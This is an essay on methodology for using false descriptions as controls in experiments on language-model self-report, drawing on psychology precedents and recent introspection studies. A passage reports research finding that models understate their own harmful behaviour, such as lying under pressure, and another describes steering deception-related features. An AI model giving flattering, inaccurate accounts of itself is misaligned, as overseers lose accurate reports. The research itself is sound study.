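# False Items as Controls in Experiments on Machine Self-Report

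## Why a self-report test needs items that are false

Experiments on machine self-report ask an AI system, usually a large language model, whether a description of its own states or behaviour is correct. Researchers run them to learn whether the system has some access to its own workings or only produces plausible sentences about them. A false item is an inaccurate description, so the correct answer is no. Experimenters mix false items with accurate ones as a control, as psychologists did with people for decades before these experiments began.

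Suppose an experimenter gives a model ten accurate descriptions of how it processes text, one at a time, and the model answers yes to nine. Those answers are evidence that the model recognised itself only if it would have answered no to false descriptions, and the experimenter didn't include any.

Nine yeses could come from recognition, or from acquiescence, survey researchers' term for the habit of agreeing with whatever statement is presented. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the effect in people. Familiar wording could also produce the yeses. A description written in the stock phrases of machine-learning textbooks resembles thousands of sentences in the model's training text, and the model may be responding to the phrases. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar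 connection for statements about the world. A model's verdicts tend to be more stable when its training text is more likely to have contained related claims.

A model can also describe itself accurately by drawing on general knowledge of language models. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that says it is a transformer-based language model. Training alone can produce this statement, without the model inspecting its internals. The forum essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives a reason to expect this: models learn mostly from text by other writers, so the word "I" in their output need not refer to the system at all.

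Adding more descriptions that are accurate would not help, because ninety yeses out of a hundred fit all four causes as well as nine out of ten do. Ten false descriptions would help distinguish the causes, since an agreeable model accepts about nine of those too, and a model that goes by wording accepts the false ones that sound right. General knowledge is harder to detect, because a model can use it to reject "you have hands" or any other description that fits no language model. A model relying on general knowledge will wrongly accept a description that fits most models but not this one, so the false items have to include some like that.

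An experimenter can also create a false item by changing the model and keeping the description the same. Lindsey requires an introspective report to be grounded, meaning that the report would change if the internal state changed. To test this, the experimenter has to ask about the state at least once when it is absent, and the description is false on that trial.

### The terms

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use "self-report" for a language model's statements about its own nature, inner workings or behaviour. Here the term also covers statements that someone else wrote and the system accepts. Comșa and Shanahan's example of a bad self-report came from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote a short poem about elephants and then said it had read the poem aloud several times while revising. The model could not read anything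 aloud, and they attribute the claim to imitation of human writers. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training models for self-consistency, lists several possible subjects of self-report: internal mechanisms, behaviour, uncertainty and weights (the numbers learned in training).

A recognition claim is the claim that a system accepts a description because the description matches the system's own state. Most of the difficulty is in showing that the match caused the acceptance. Comșa and Shanahan likewise call an accurate report introspective only if a causal process links the internal state to the report.

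A description or question is a true item if the correct answer, for this system on this trial, is yes, and a false item if the correct answer is no. The same sentence can therefore be true on one trial and false on another. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro whether its sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, was high or low. They ran it at 0.5 on some occasions and at 1.5 on others. "Your temperature is low" is a true item at 0.5 and a false item at 1.5.

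The hit rate is the share of true items that the system accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false items that it accepts. For the ten descriptions, the hit rate is 0.9 and the false-alarm rate is unknown. If the false-alarm rate were also 0.9, the answers would carry no information about which descriptions were accurate, but if it were 0.1, they would carry a good deal. Discrimination is how well the answers separate true items from false ones, and response bias is a tendency to answer yes or no regardless of the item.

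Some experiments change a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Injection, or steering, adds a vector that stands for a concept to the activations while the model runs. Lindsey made a vector for "all caps" by subtracting a model's activations on a control prompt from its activations on a prompt in capital letters. With such vectors injected at the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported and named the concept about 20% of the time.

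A model gives probabilities to possible next words such as "yes" and "no". An experimenter with access to these answer probabilities can read them whichever word the model produces. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the probability of "Yes" when a model judges whether it knows the answer to a question, and counts anything above one half as a yes. The paper's "illusion rate" is the share of yeses among questions where the right judgement is no, which is a false-alarm rate.

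### What "falsifiable" means here

In this setting, a recognition claim is falsifiable when the experimenter has specified in advance a pattern of answers that would refute it. With ten true and ten false descriptions, for example, the claim might fail if the model accepts five or more of the false ones. Including false items is not enough without such a criterion, because an experimenter who waits for the data can interpret almost any result as support.

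Other work on language models has used the same form. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of error and overconfidence, registered its hypotheses before any response was scored. One was that the error rate on underspecified niche questions would exceed the rate on clear general ones by at least 15 percentage points. A gap of 14 points would have refuted it. The researchers later rephrased some of the hypotheses but still tested the original wording.

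Hedberg (2025), in *Recognizing internal states in AI*, used the term "falsifiability controls" for the false items in a recognition experiment similar to the opening case. ChatGPT-4o wrote a pair of statements for each of thirty emotions. For 26 of them, one statement described in computational metaphors how ChatGPT-4o processed that emotion. For the other four, selected by a dice roll, both statements described some other emotion. Eleven other chat models picked the statement that felt "most internally aligned" and scored it between 0 and 1. They chose the computational description in 278 of 286 votes on the 26 ordinary items. On the four false items, all eleven models answered "FALSE", with average scores of 0.05 to 0.07.

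Models could achieve this apparently excellent discrimination through reading comprehension alone. Each trial named the emotion, so anyone who knows what grief is could see that a text about something else did not fit. The instructions also warned the models that there would be bogus items and asked for low scores on them.

Another model, Qwen3-235B, took the test without the collaborative preparation that the others had received. Its answers denied inner experience throughout. It repeatedly answered "FALSE" to favoured descriptions while scoring them above the alternatives, by 0.23 on average, and Hedberg counts this as the most compelling evidence of recognition in the study. Acceptance and rejection therefore both counted as support for the claim. Testing the claim required deciding before the first trial what result would count against it, perhaps equal scores.

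### Precedents in research on people

Psychologists had the same problem with people's reports about their own minds. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people who explain why they acted often have no access to the cause and give a plausible one instead. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it.

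Their review also describes something much like a false item, in an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they thought of making a pendulum. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned his hint. Maier had shown some other people a different hint first, a weight twirling on a cord, which he had established was useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had played any part. Without this result, the third who mentioned the real hint would look like evidence of some self-knowledge.

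An accurate report does not prove awareness either, as another experiment in the same review shows. Women read a job applicant's file and said how far each of several facts, such as a spilled cup of coffee, had influenced their judgements of her. Observers who had never seen the file guessed at the influence from a one-line summary of each fact. The readers' average reports correlated with the observers' average guesses at between .77 and .99, depending on the judgement. For the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at .94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses at .98. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an outside observer's guess.

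*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) disputes their argument, objecting that the review is selective, that the participants' sense of what the experimenters expected could explain the data, and that similar answers from participants and observers don't imply a lack of access. The last objection seems right. If participants only match observers, their self-knowledge is unproven, but they may still have it. The proposal is still valid, though, as a requirement for anyone who claims recognition.

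The experiment in Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) was even closer to the ten accurate descriptions. Forer gave the 39 students in his introductory psychology class a questionnaire about hobbies, reading and ambitions, and a week later he handed each of them a typed personality sketch with the student's name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, taken largely from a newsstand astrology book. On average, students marked 10.2 of the statements as true, and 38 students accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself". When asked how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, 34 students rated it 4 or 5 out of 5, and all but one rated the questionnaire itself that highly.

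The students had some reason to accept the sketch, since most people do criticise themselves. Forer's point was that a statement true of nearly everyone cannot show that a test has detected anything specific to the person taking it, just as having two eyes does not distinguish one vertebrate from another. "You generate text one token at a time" is similarly true of nearly every language model. If the sketch had included statements that were false of a particular student, that student's acceptance of them would have made the questionnaire less credible.

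*The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) describes a questionnaire that includes topics that do not exist. It asks people to rate their familiarity with 150 topics, from 0 (never heard of it) to 6. The topics are divided into ten categories of fifteen, and three in each category are invented. The physical sciences category mixes the invented cholarine, ultra-lipid and plates of parallax with real topics like plate tectonics and the Manhattan Project. When any rating above 0 was counted as a claim to know the topic, 137 students claimed to know 44% of the real topics (the hit rate) and 25% of the invented ones (the false-alarm rate).

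Without the invented topics, the .44 could be mistaken for a measure of knowledge. Including them let Paulhus and colleagues use the same ratings to compute an accuracy score, which correlated with intelligence test results, and a bias score, which correlated with narcissism. An earlier consumer survey, by Phillips and Clancy in 1972, asked only about things that did not exist. Such a survey can detect over-claiming but can't measure what people know, so a test needs both true and false items. In a second study, Paulhus and colleagues found that students over-claimed less when warned that some topics were not real, so telling a model that a test contains false items may also affect its answers.

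The questionnaire cannot be used unchanged on machines. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports that a GPT model scored perfectly on an over-claiming questionnaire the first two times it was tested, and the measure was of no further use to the study. An invented chemical is false for everybody, so a model can reject it if it knows enough chemistry. A self-report test needs items that are false of the particular system at the time it is tested.

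### State and description

The experimenter can therefore vary both whether the system is in the state under study and whether the description is true. Crossing these two factors gives four kinds of trial. In the table, the state is an injected concept, "bread", but a habit that one model has and its sibling lacks would work equally well.

| | Description true: correct answer yes | Description false: correct answer no |
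|---|---|---|
| State present ("bread" injected) | "Is there an injected concept?" A yes is a hit. | "Is the injected concept 'sea'?" or "Do you have hands?" A yes suggests that the answer does not depend on what the question describes. |
| State absent (nothing altered) | "Is this a run without any injection?" A no suggests a leaning towards rejection. | "Is there an injected concept?" This is a sham trial: the usual question, with nothing altered. A yes is a false alarm. |

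A system that agrees with everything answers yes in all four cells, and one that rejects everything answers no in all four. If injection only makes a model more inclined to say yes, the yeses fill the top row. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) checks for this by asking models under injection about hands, touch, mental images and seeing the user's face. Injection somewhat increased agreement with such false claims, but the models affirmed an injected thought more readily than an impossible bodily experience.

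A system with general knowledge but no access to the state produces the most awkward pattern. It answers as if nobody had tampered with it, so it answers correctly throughout the bottom row and on both questions in the top right cell. It fails only where the correct answer is that a concept is present. Because a system that recognises nothing can get three of the four cells right, an experiment that reports only how many false items its model rejected has not yet tested recognition.

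## Choosing a claim whose false descriptions are known to be false

A false item is useful only if it is false, and survey researchers have found that this is easy to get wrong. To catch people who fill in questionnaires without reading them, they include statements such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns" and assume that anyone paying attention will disagree. In *I'm paid biweekly, just not by leprechauns*, Curran and Hauser (2019) had people answer such items aloud, and some gave valid reasons for the supposedly wrong answer. Rosenzweig, Edelman and Moss recount a few in *Examples of Good (and Bad) Attention Check Questions in Surveys*. People might agree with the leprechaun item because they were paid biweekly, just by somebody else. Others agreed that they enjoyed "parabanjology", an invented word, because it sounded interesting and they didn't want to rule it out. Curran and Hauser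 found that the problem varied a good deal from item to item, and that items developed for the purpose tended to work better than borrowed or improvised ones.

A description of a language model can also be true when the experimenter assumes it is false. "You remember your earlier conversations" is false of a bare model but true of one whose operator has connected it to a store of past chats. If the connected model says yes, an experimenter who improvised the item will record a correct answer as a false alarm. Asking the model to explain its answer can expose the mistake, even if the explanation is worthless as self-report, because it only has to help the experimenter notice a reading of the item on which yes is correct.

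The experimenter needs evidence that an item is false, beyond the fact that it sounds absurd. The strongest evidence can come from a state the experimenter imposes, followed by a disposition trained into the system with randomly chosen values, a documented fact about the system, and a quantity measured in its activations. Claims about experience come last because there is no agreed way to check them.

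### States that the experimenter imposes

If the researcher has injected nothing on a trial, the claim "there is an injected concept" is false, regardless of one's views about language models. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that experiments on human introspection cannot supply this kind of intervention, where the ground truth is known. Comșa and Shanahan's test also uses an imposed state, the sampling temperature.

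Researchers can be certain only about what they did. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that in Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual exactly when the researcher has injected something. The answers therefore cannot show whether the model is reporting "someone altered my activations" or "my state is unusual". Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, so the first description is false but the second can still be true.

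### Dispositions trained in with random values

An experimenter can also give a model a lasting habit and then ask about it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 agents, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Each agent's options differed on the same five attributes, which for condos included floor area and ceiling height. For each agent, the researchers drew five weights at random between -100 and +100, one per attribute. To score an option, they put its attribute values on a common scale, multiplied each by its weight and added the results. The agent preferred the option with the higher score. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 5,000 examples of these choices, 50 per agent. The examples never included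 the weights.

To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had each model make 50 new choices per agent, each in a separate conversation, and estimated from these the weights the model was using. These learned weights correlated with the random targets at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. In ten further conversations per agent, the researchers asked the model to consider a choice and report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without giving the choice, so that it could not infer its preferences from its own decisions. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini.

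When models without the fine-tuning answered the same questions, their reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' learned weights at only .10 and -.01, so general knowledge about condos and refrigerators explains very little of the result.

In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report their weights. They gave the models the correct weights for half of the agents and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to .74 and .75. In a third experiment, the same kind of training also helped with 100 new agents. The models had not been taught preferences for these agents and relied on their own ideas of what a character such as Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

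The models gave numbers and were never asked to reject a description, but the design would make it easy to confirm that a description is false. Suppose Macbeth was randomly assigned a weight of +80 on ceiling height and the model learned it. "When choosing for Macbeth, you prefer low ceilings" is then false. Common sense about housing doesn't help the model reject it, because the weight could just as easily have been -80, and both descriptions are equally plausible to anyone who hasn't seen the weights or the choices.

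The targets account for only about 71% and 76% of the variance in the learned weights, so a description that contradicts the target may still be true of the model. The experimenter should therefore write items from the learned weights and leave out attributes with weights near zero, where the sign is uncertain. The false description should reverse all five signs rather than use a second random set of weights, which would match the sign of at least one true weight 31 times out of 32.

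The new agents in the third experiment have no randomly assigned weights, so a model that knows most people like quiet hotels can choose and report accordingly without consulting anything about itself. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found signs of this when they repeated the work on Qwen3, a family of open models. Before any fine-tuning, all but the smallest model gave reports that matched their choices better than chance, and the researchers suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports. But common sense doesn't obviously explain why training on random weights improved the reports about new agents.

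Atkinson and colleagues also showed that a model can have a disposition and be unable to report it. Partway through training, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated with the target weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. Later in training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. The researchers have no firm explanation. A model with such a negative correlation would tend to accept reversed descriptions and reject accurate ones, and an experimenter could discover this only by knowing which descriptions were accurate.

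None of this establishes how the models report accurately. Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test whether the models were introspecting, and that fine-tuning may have taught the models to report the weights as well as use them. Singh and colleagues call the study the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature, but they also caution that the reports may come from stored facts about the model instead of from monitoring a decision as it happens. The false items would be false either way, but rejecting them would show only that a model has accurate knowledge of its own habits, not that it recognizes its current state.

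### Documented facts

An experimenter can know a model's specifications as certainly as any condition the experiment imposes. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and Qwen3-14B has 40, so "you have 40 layers" is false of the first and true of the second. General knowledge of language models is not enough to judge such an item. "You have 36 layers" would not distinguish the 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions, which both have 36.

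Documented facts rank below trained-in dispositions because the experimenter can't assign them at random, as with a model's number of layers. Companies also don't publish every specification of their closed models. The documents that record a fact may be in the model's training text, or the developer may have trained the model to state it, as in Lindsey's example of the model that calls itself a transformer. A model that rejects "you have 40 layers" may therefore have learned the right number from a record, as people learn their blood type. Such items are useful for checking that a model understands the questions and can say no.

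### Quantities measured in the activations

Some descriptions concern what is happening inside the network during a particular run, so the experimenter has to take measurements to check them. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to make 1,000 numbered observations of what happened when it processed the question "what are you?", inventing words for whatever it found. Over 50 runs, Dadfar counted "loop" and related words such as "recursive" and "circular". He compared the counts with the autocorrelation of the activations, which is how similar their size at each token (a word or piece of a word) was to their size at the previous token. Runs with more loop words tended to have higher autocorrelation (r = 0.44).

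As a control, the same model wrote 25 texts about external things that loop, such as roller coasters, knitting and highway interchanges. These texts had about nine times as many loop words (39 per text against 4.4), but the correlation between loop words and repetitive activations was 0.05, so writing the word "loop" is not enough to make activations repetitive. The control did detect this kind of problem with "surge" and related words. Their correlation with peak activation size was 0.44 in self-description, as strong as the correlation for "loop", but it was 0.60 in texts about external things such as ocean waves and electrical systems.

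The control does not rule out a common cause within the self-description runs. A list of 1,000 observations easily becomes repetitive, and repetitive text might produce both steadier activations and more talk of loops without the model detecting anything. The word "pull", which came from the prompt, correlated with autocorrelation at 0.40, almost as strongly as "loop". The samples are also small, and the difference between 0.44 and 0.05 has a p-value of about .10 by the standard test for two independent correlations. The contrast is clearer in a second model, Qwen 2.5-32B, where "mirror" correlated with slow oscillations in activation size at 0.62 during self-description and at -0.09 in other text. However, "mirror" is not an obvious word for a slow oscillation.

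The main obstacle to making false items from descriptions of a model's processing is that the words don't specify a measurement. To call "your processing is looping" false on some run, an experimenter must first decide that "looping" means autocorrelation at a particular layer, and then how low the autocorrelation has to be. Dadfar paired words with measurements by their meaning but did not pre-register the word categories, and a different pairing would make different descriptions false. He accepts that the correspondence between words and measurements is not self-knowledge.

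The timing of the measurement matters too. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied eight open models using probes, which are directions in the activations that separate, for example, happy from sad responses. They read each probe before and after asking the model to rate its state from 0 to 9. Asking the question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a question about the length of the previous reply. The ratings followed the score after the question much more closely than the score before it. "You are happy" could therefore be false when the experimenter takes the reading and true by the time the model answers. It is also uncertain which concept a rating reflects, because a rating tracked its own probe better than the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and concept.

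A model may be able to work out even a well-measured label from the text. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels computed from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did just as well.

An experimenter can reduce these uncertainties by first testing the measure in a setting where a stronger source establishes the truth. Atkinson and colleagues argue that no internal measure can be validated without such a setting. Their measure compares the parts of the network that matter for choosing with the parts that matter for reporting. The similarity averaged 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that didn't. They could make this comparison only because they had trained random weights into the models. Scores in the two groups overlapped, so a low score for a single model isn't enough to conclude that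 its self-description is false.

*Mapping the Mirror* (2026), a preprint, took claims that Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini had made about their own processing and tested them against geometric patterns in the activations of other, smaller models. It reports that 77–89% of the claims were validated, but its published summary gives no validation rate for deliberately false claims, so there is no baseline for judging that result. Claims that hold for models that never made them may also be true of nearly any model, just as Forer's personality sketch was true of nearly everyone.

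### Claims about experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, ran a careful experiment on a claim that nobody can confirm or refute. They told seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to "focus on any focus itself" and keep feeding their output back into their input. They then asked each model what direct subjective experience, if any, there was in the current state of the interaction. Another language model judged whether each answer reported an experience. Each of the three control conditions had 50 trials per model. In the first, the model wrote a history of the Roman Empire; in the second, it generated ideas about consciousness; and in the third, it received only the final question.

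After the focusing prompt, the models reported experience in 66% to 100% of trials. In the control conditions, six of the seven models did so in at most 2% of trials. Neither a long self-continuing task nor the topic of consciousness is therefore enough to produce the reports. These controls suit the researchers' question, which was whether self-referential prompting makes such claims more frequent.

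These controls are not false items, however, because they change the prompt but not the claim under test. Nobody knows whether "there is subjective experience here" is false of a model writing about Rome, or true of a model focusing on focus. The seventh model, Claude 4 Opus, reported experience in all of the trials with the focusing prompt, but also in 82% of the history trials and in every trial that consisted of the question alone. The experiment can't show whether those last reports were 50 false alarms or 50 correct answers from a model whose experience did not depend on the prompt.

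Berg and colleagues tried to get around this by testing honesty. In Llama 3.3 70B, they adjusted activation features that interpretability tools had labelled as related to deception and role-play. After the focusing prompt, the model affirmed being conscious in 96% of trials with these features suppressed and 16% with them amplified. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was also higher under suppression (0.44) than under amplification (0.20). The researchers suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies being conscious.

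This is some evidence against the view that the model was merely acting out a conscious character. But unlike TruthfulQA, the question about consciousness has no answer key. A model that has learned how people write about their inner lives can say something false about itself without deception, a possibility Berg and colleagues raise. They do not claim that the models are conscious.

An experimenter who wants a falsifiable test is better off choosing a claim whose truth can be established more reliably than that of a claim about experience. Some statements about experience are false, such as "you can feel the keyboard under your fingers", but rejecting that one takes only general knowledge, so it doesn't test the disputed claim.

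## Writing the false descriptions

A false description is a good test item only if someone unfamiliar with the system would find it as believable as the true ones. If the true descriptions read like an engineer's notes and the false ones like jokes, a model can sort them by style without using any knowledge of itself.

### Alternatives that look equally likely

The psychologist David Lykken based an interrogation method on this requirement. Examiners use his guilty knowledge test, now called the concealed information test, to look for signs that a suspect recognises details of a crime. *It's a match!?* (Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bank robber who escapes by car. The examiner asks how the robber fled and reads out five answers: train, bike, taxi, car and bus. The robber should respond more strongly to "car" than to the other answers, while an innocent suspect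 has no reason to single it out.

Lykken tried the method in 1959 on 49 students, who acted out a murder, a theft, both or neither. An interrogator then read every student six multiple-choice questions about each crime while measuring the electrical response of the skin. In one question, the interrogator asked which unusual object was in the murder room: a record, an easel, a candy box or a chess set. For seven of the twelve questions, the right answer varied at random from student to student, so the interrogator did not know it. Students scored two points on a question if their response to the right answer was the strongest, and one if it was the second strongest. They scored more than six of the twelve possible points in 44 of the 50 interrogations about a crime they had committed, and in none of the 48 about a crime they had not.

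The result for innocent students depends on the options. Lykken calculated that with ten questions of five options each, fewer than 3.3% of innocent people would respond most strongly to the right answer on more than four of them. This assumes that the right answer is no more likely than the average alternative to provoke a response from an innocent person. If the choices had been a chess set, a submarine and a volcano, innocent students could have picked out the chess set too. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* states the rule: "all options would seem equally plausible to unknowledgeable individuals".

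Police line-ups need the same property. A line-up places a suspect among fillers, people whom the police know to be innocent. *Eyewitness Identification Procedures* (Wells et al., 1998) describes an experiment in which witnesses to a staged crime saw a line-up without the culprit. The witnesses picked somebody about equally often whether everyone in the line-up fitted the culprit's general description or only one person did. But they picked an innocent person who fitted it far more often, and more confidently, when nobody else did. Wells and colleagues attribute this to relative judgement, in which witnesses compare the faces with each other and choose the best match. A language model can choose an accurate description of itself in the same way if the false descriptions around it are clumsy.

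*Lineup fairness* (Carlson, Jones and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of choosing lineup fillers. Witnesses to a filmed mock crime were more accurate when the fillers matched a description of the culprit than when they matched the suspect's appearance, possibly because the second method made the faces too alike. For self-report experiments, this suggests that a false description should match the true one on whatever an outsider could know about the system, and differ from it on the point under test.

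Relative judgement is also a reason to present descriptions one at a time. Wells and colleagues found strong evidence that witnesses who see one face at a time are better at telling whether the culprit is there. Others disagree, and Carlson and colleagues draw on a theory that seeing all the faces together helps witnesses ignore the features the faces share. A simpler reason applies to language models. A model that has to choose between two descriptions cannot reject both, so its choice does not show that it would have accepted either one alone. An experimenter who still wants side-by-side choices can borrow the blank line-up, which contains no suspect. In one experiment, witnesses who rejected a blank line-up were far less likely to pick an innocent person from the real one. The equivalent here is a set of false descriptions with "none of these" as an option.

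### From a true description to a false one

Consider a hypothetical experiment modelled on the one by Plunkett and colleagues. An experimenter takes two copies of a language model and trains each to choose between flats. Every listing gives the monthly rent, the floor area and the hours of daylight. For copy A, the experimenter draws three weights at random between -100 and +100, and redraws any that fall close to zero. For copy B, the experimenter draws new amounts but gives each weight the opposite sign to copy A's. The copies see only examples of choices, never the weights. Suppose that their choices after training imply these weights, with the three attributes on a common scale:

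| Hypothetical weights | Price | Size | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before training | -40 | +60 | +50 |
| Copy A | -80 | -30 | +55 |
| Copy B | +35 | +85 | -60 |

A positive weight means that the model prefers more of an attribute. The original model has a common-sense preference for cheap, large, bright flats. Copy A prefers cheap, small, bright flats, and copy B prefers expensive, large, dark ones.

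The experimenter starts with a true description, such as "You prefer flats with lower rents, less floor space and more daylight, and you give rent the most weight." This should come from the measured weights, not from the model's own account of itself. *The Quine Test* (2026) examined whether one model's description of itself lets another model make the same choices on 110 preference questions. These descriptions improved the match by less than 0.01 over a generic prompt, while a list of the first model's actual answers improved it by 0.097. Summaries based on records of the model's choices did no better than its own account. But when researchers had installed a model's preferences with an explicit policy, the model's self-description worked almost as well as the policy itself. A description needs that kind of specific content before anyone can write a false version of it.

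The next step is to list the parts of each description that can be checked. Copy A's description has four: a direction for each of the three attributes, and the claim that rent has the most weight. "You have a practical approach to housing" has no checkable parts, because no set of choices would show it to be false.

The experimenter then changes one part, such as "more daylight" to "less daylight", and keeps everything else the same. If two parts change, a rejection doesn't show which change the model noticed. Sentences with only one part, such as "You prefer flats with more daylight", are even easier to interpret and should make up most of the set.

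Finally, the experimenter compares the new sentence with the original and removes any other difference. Length is easy to match by counting words, but tone and technical vocabulary take more care. *The Mirror Persists* collected descriptions of processing from eight models, rewrote them in standard machine-learning terms and had models choose between pairs of them. The strongest preferences survived rewording, but experiential vocabulary accounted for part of the models' aversion to some descriptions. If the true descriptions in a recognition test used one vocabulary and the false ones another, an experimenter could mistake a similar effect for self-knowledge.

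Flattery can have a large effect. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models to predict how often they would do things such as lie under pressure or abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and compared the predictions with measured rates on nine behavioural tests. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, the models' predictions about themselves were about 15 percentage points lower than their predictions about "capable AI agents in general". On a test of capability, where a high rate is creditable, their predictions about themselves were higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is descriptive, but they had predicted in advance that models would understate harmful behaviour, and the models did.

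A model with this bias rejects unflattering descriptions of itself whether they are true or false. If most of the false items are unflattering, the bias looks like an ability to tell true descriptions from false ones. The experimenter can include equal numbers of flattering and unflattering items in both the true set and the false set, or choose a topic where neither answer is more flattering. The example of liking bright or dark flats meets this second condition, since neither preference is more admirable.

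Plausibility is harder to judge, since the experimenter knows which descriptions are true. Even with random weights, common sense may make some descriptions seem more plausible than others. Most people would guess, for example, that a model prefers more daylight. The crossed design described below has to account for this.

The level of detail should also match what the system could have learned. Geven and colleagues had pairs of people plan a mock robbery and learn some details in general terms ("car") and others in specific ones ("Citroën"). The participants then denied all knowledge of the plan in a computer test that measured their reaction times. The test detected their knowledge better when it used the same level of detail as the plan. Similarly, copy A may have learned that it likes bright flats but not that its weight on daylight is 55. A copy that accepts the false item "Your weight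 on daylight is 70" may still know that it prefers bright flats. Specific numbers should also not appear only in the true items, since precision can make a statement sound true.

An experimenter can find out which features to match by adapting a procedure from *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, a study of eyewitnesses. Eighteen volunteers described each culprit, and the researchers kept any feature that at least half of them mentioned, such as light brown hair or a round face. They then used these descriptions to select fillers, with help from new volunteers. Readers of a true self-description could likewise say what they notice about it, perhaps that it is short, formal and slightly technical. The false versions should then have the same features. The experimenter can also test the finished items on outsiders.

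No such list will be complete. *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity* warns that witnesses' descriptions often omit important information, and that some features of a face are hard to put into words. Sentences can also differ in ways that readers respond to but don't mention.

### Balancing yes and no

An easy way to make a true sentence false is to insert "not". If an experimenter does this throughout, every false item contains the word and no true item does, so a model can get a perfect score by rejecting negative sentences. The remedy is to write four versions of each claim. For copy A's preference for daylight, they are:

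| | Correct answer yes | Correct answer no |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentence | "You prefer flats with more daylight." | "You prefer flats with less daylight." |
| Negative sentence | "You do not prefer flats with less daylight." | "You do not prefer flats with more daylight." |

A model that always answers yes or always answers no gets two of the four right. So does one that accepts positive sentences and rejects negative ones, or one that ignores the "not" and answers yes whenever a sentence contains "more daylight". To get all four right, a model has to combine the direction with the negation and compare the result with its own preference.

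"You do not prefer flats with less daylight" is less specific than "You prefer flats with more daylight", because it is also true of a system that has no preference about daylight. This doesn't matter if the weight on daylight is far from zero, as it is here. Some models may also handle negation badly. A model that does well on the positive sentences and scores at chance on the negative ones may be able to identify its preference but misread the question.

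Each version should go into a separate conversation. A model that sees two of them together can work out that they contradict each other, and its second answer then depends partly on its first.

### Six kinds of false description

False descriptions differ in how much a system has to know to reject them. The easiest to reject are absurd, like the leprechaun item that Curran and Hauser studied. For example, "You ask the furniture which flat to choose" is false of everyone. A model that rejects it has probably read the sentence and can say no, which is worth establishing first. But the model needs no information about itself to do this, so even a perfect record on such items is not evidence of recognition.

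A description can also be false because it describes something this kind of system can't do. "You walk through each flat before you choose" could be true of a human tenant but not of a language model reading listings. Rejecting it shows that the model answers as a language model rather than as one of the people whose writing it learned from. A model can learn from training alone that such a description is false, as in Lindsey's transformer example.

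An invented term tests for over-claiming, like the made-up topics in the questionnaire by Paulhus and colleagues. The experimenter might write "You compare the fendric ratings in the listings", where "fendric" means nothing. The sentence has to make a definite claim, since a sentence with a meaningless word may be neither true nor false. This one is false because the listings contain only rent, floor area and daylight. A model may reject it only because it knows that "fendric" isn't a word.

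A description that is true of another system is the first kind that a model cannot reject from general knowledge of language models alone, but it works only where systems differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of a model's behaviour is its own with the formula 1 - (r/c)², where r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. The result was about 0.04 for capability, because models mostly do worse on the same subjects, and as high as 0.97 for tests of whether AI agents follow policies. A description of which subjects another model does worse on would therefore usually be true of the tested model as well. Where systems do differ, rejecting the other system's description shows that the model has some information specific to itself, though this could be a fact it has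 memorised, such as its number of layers.

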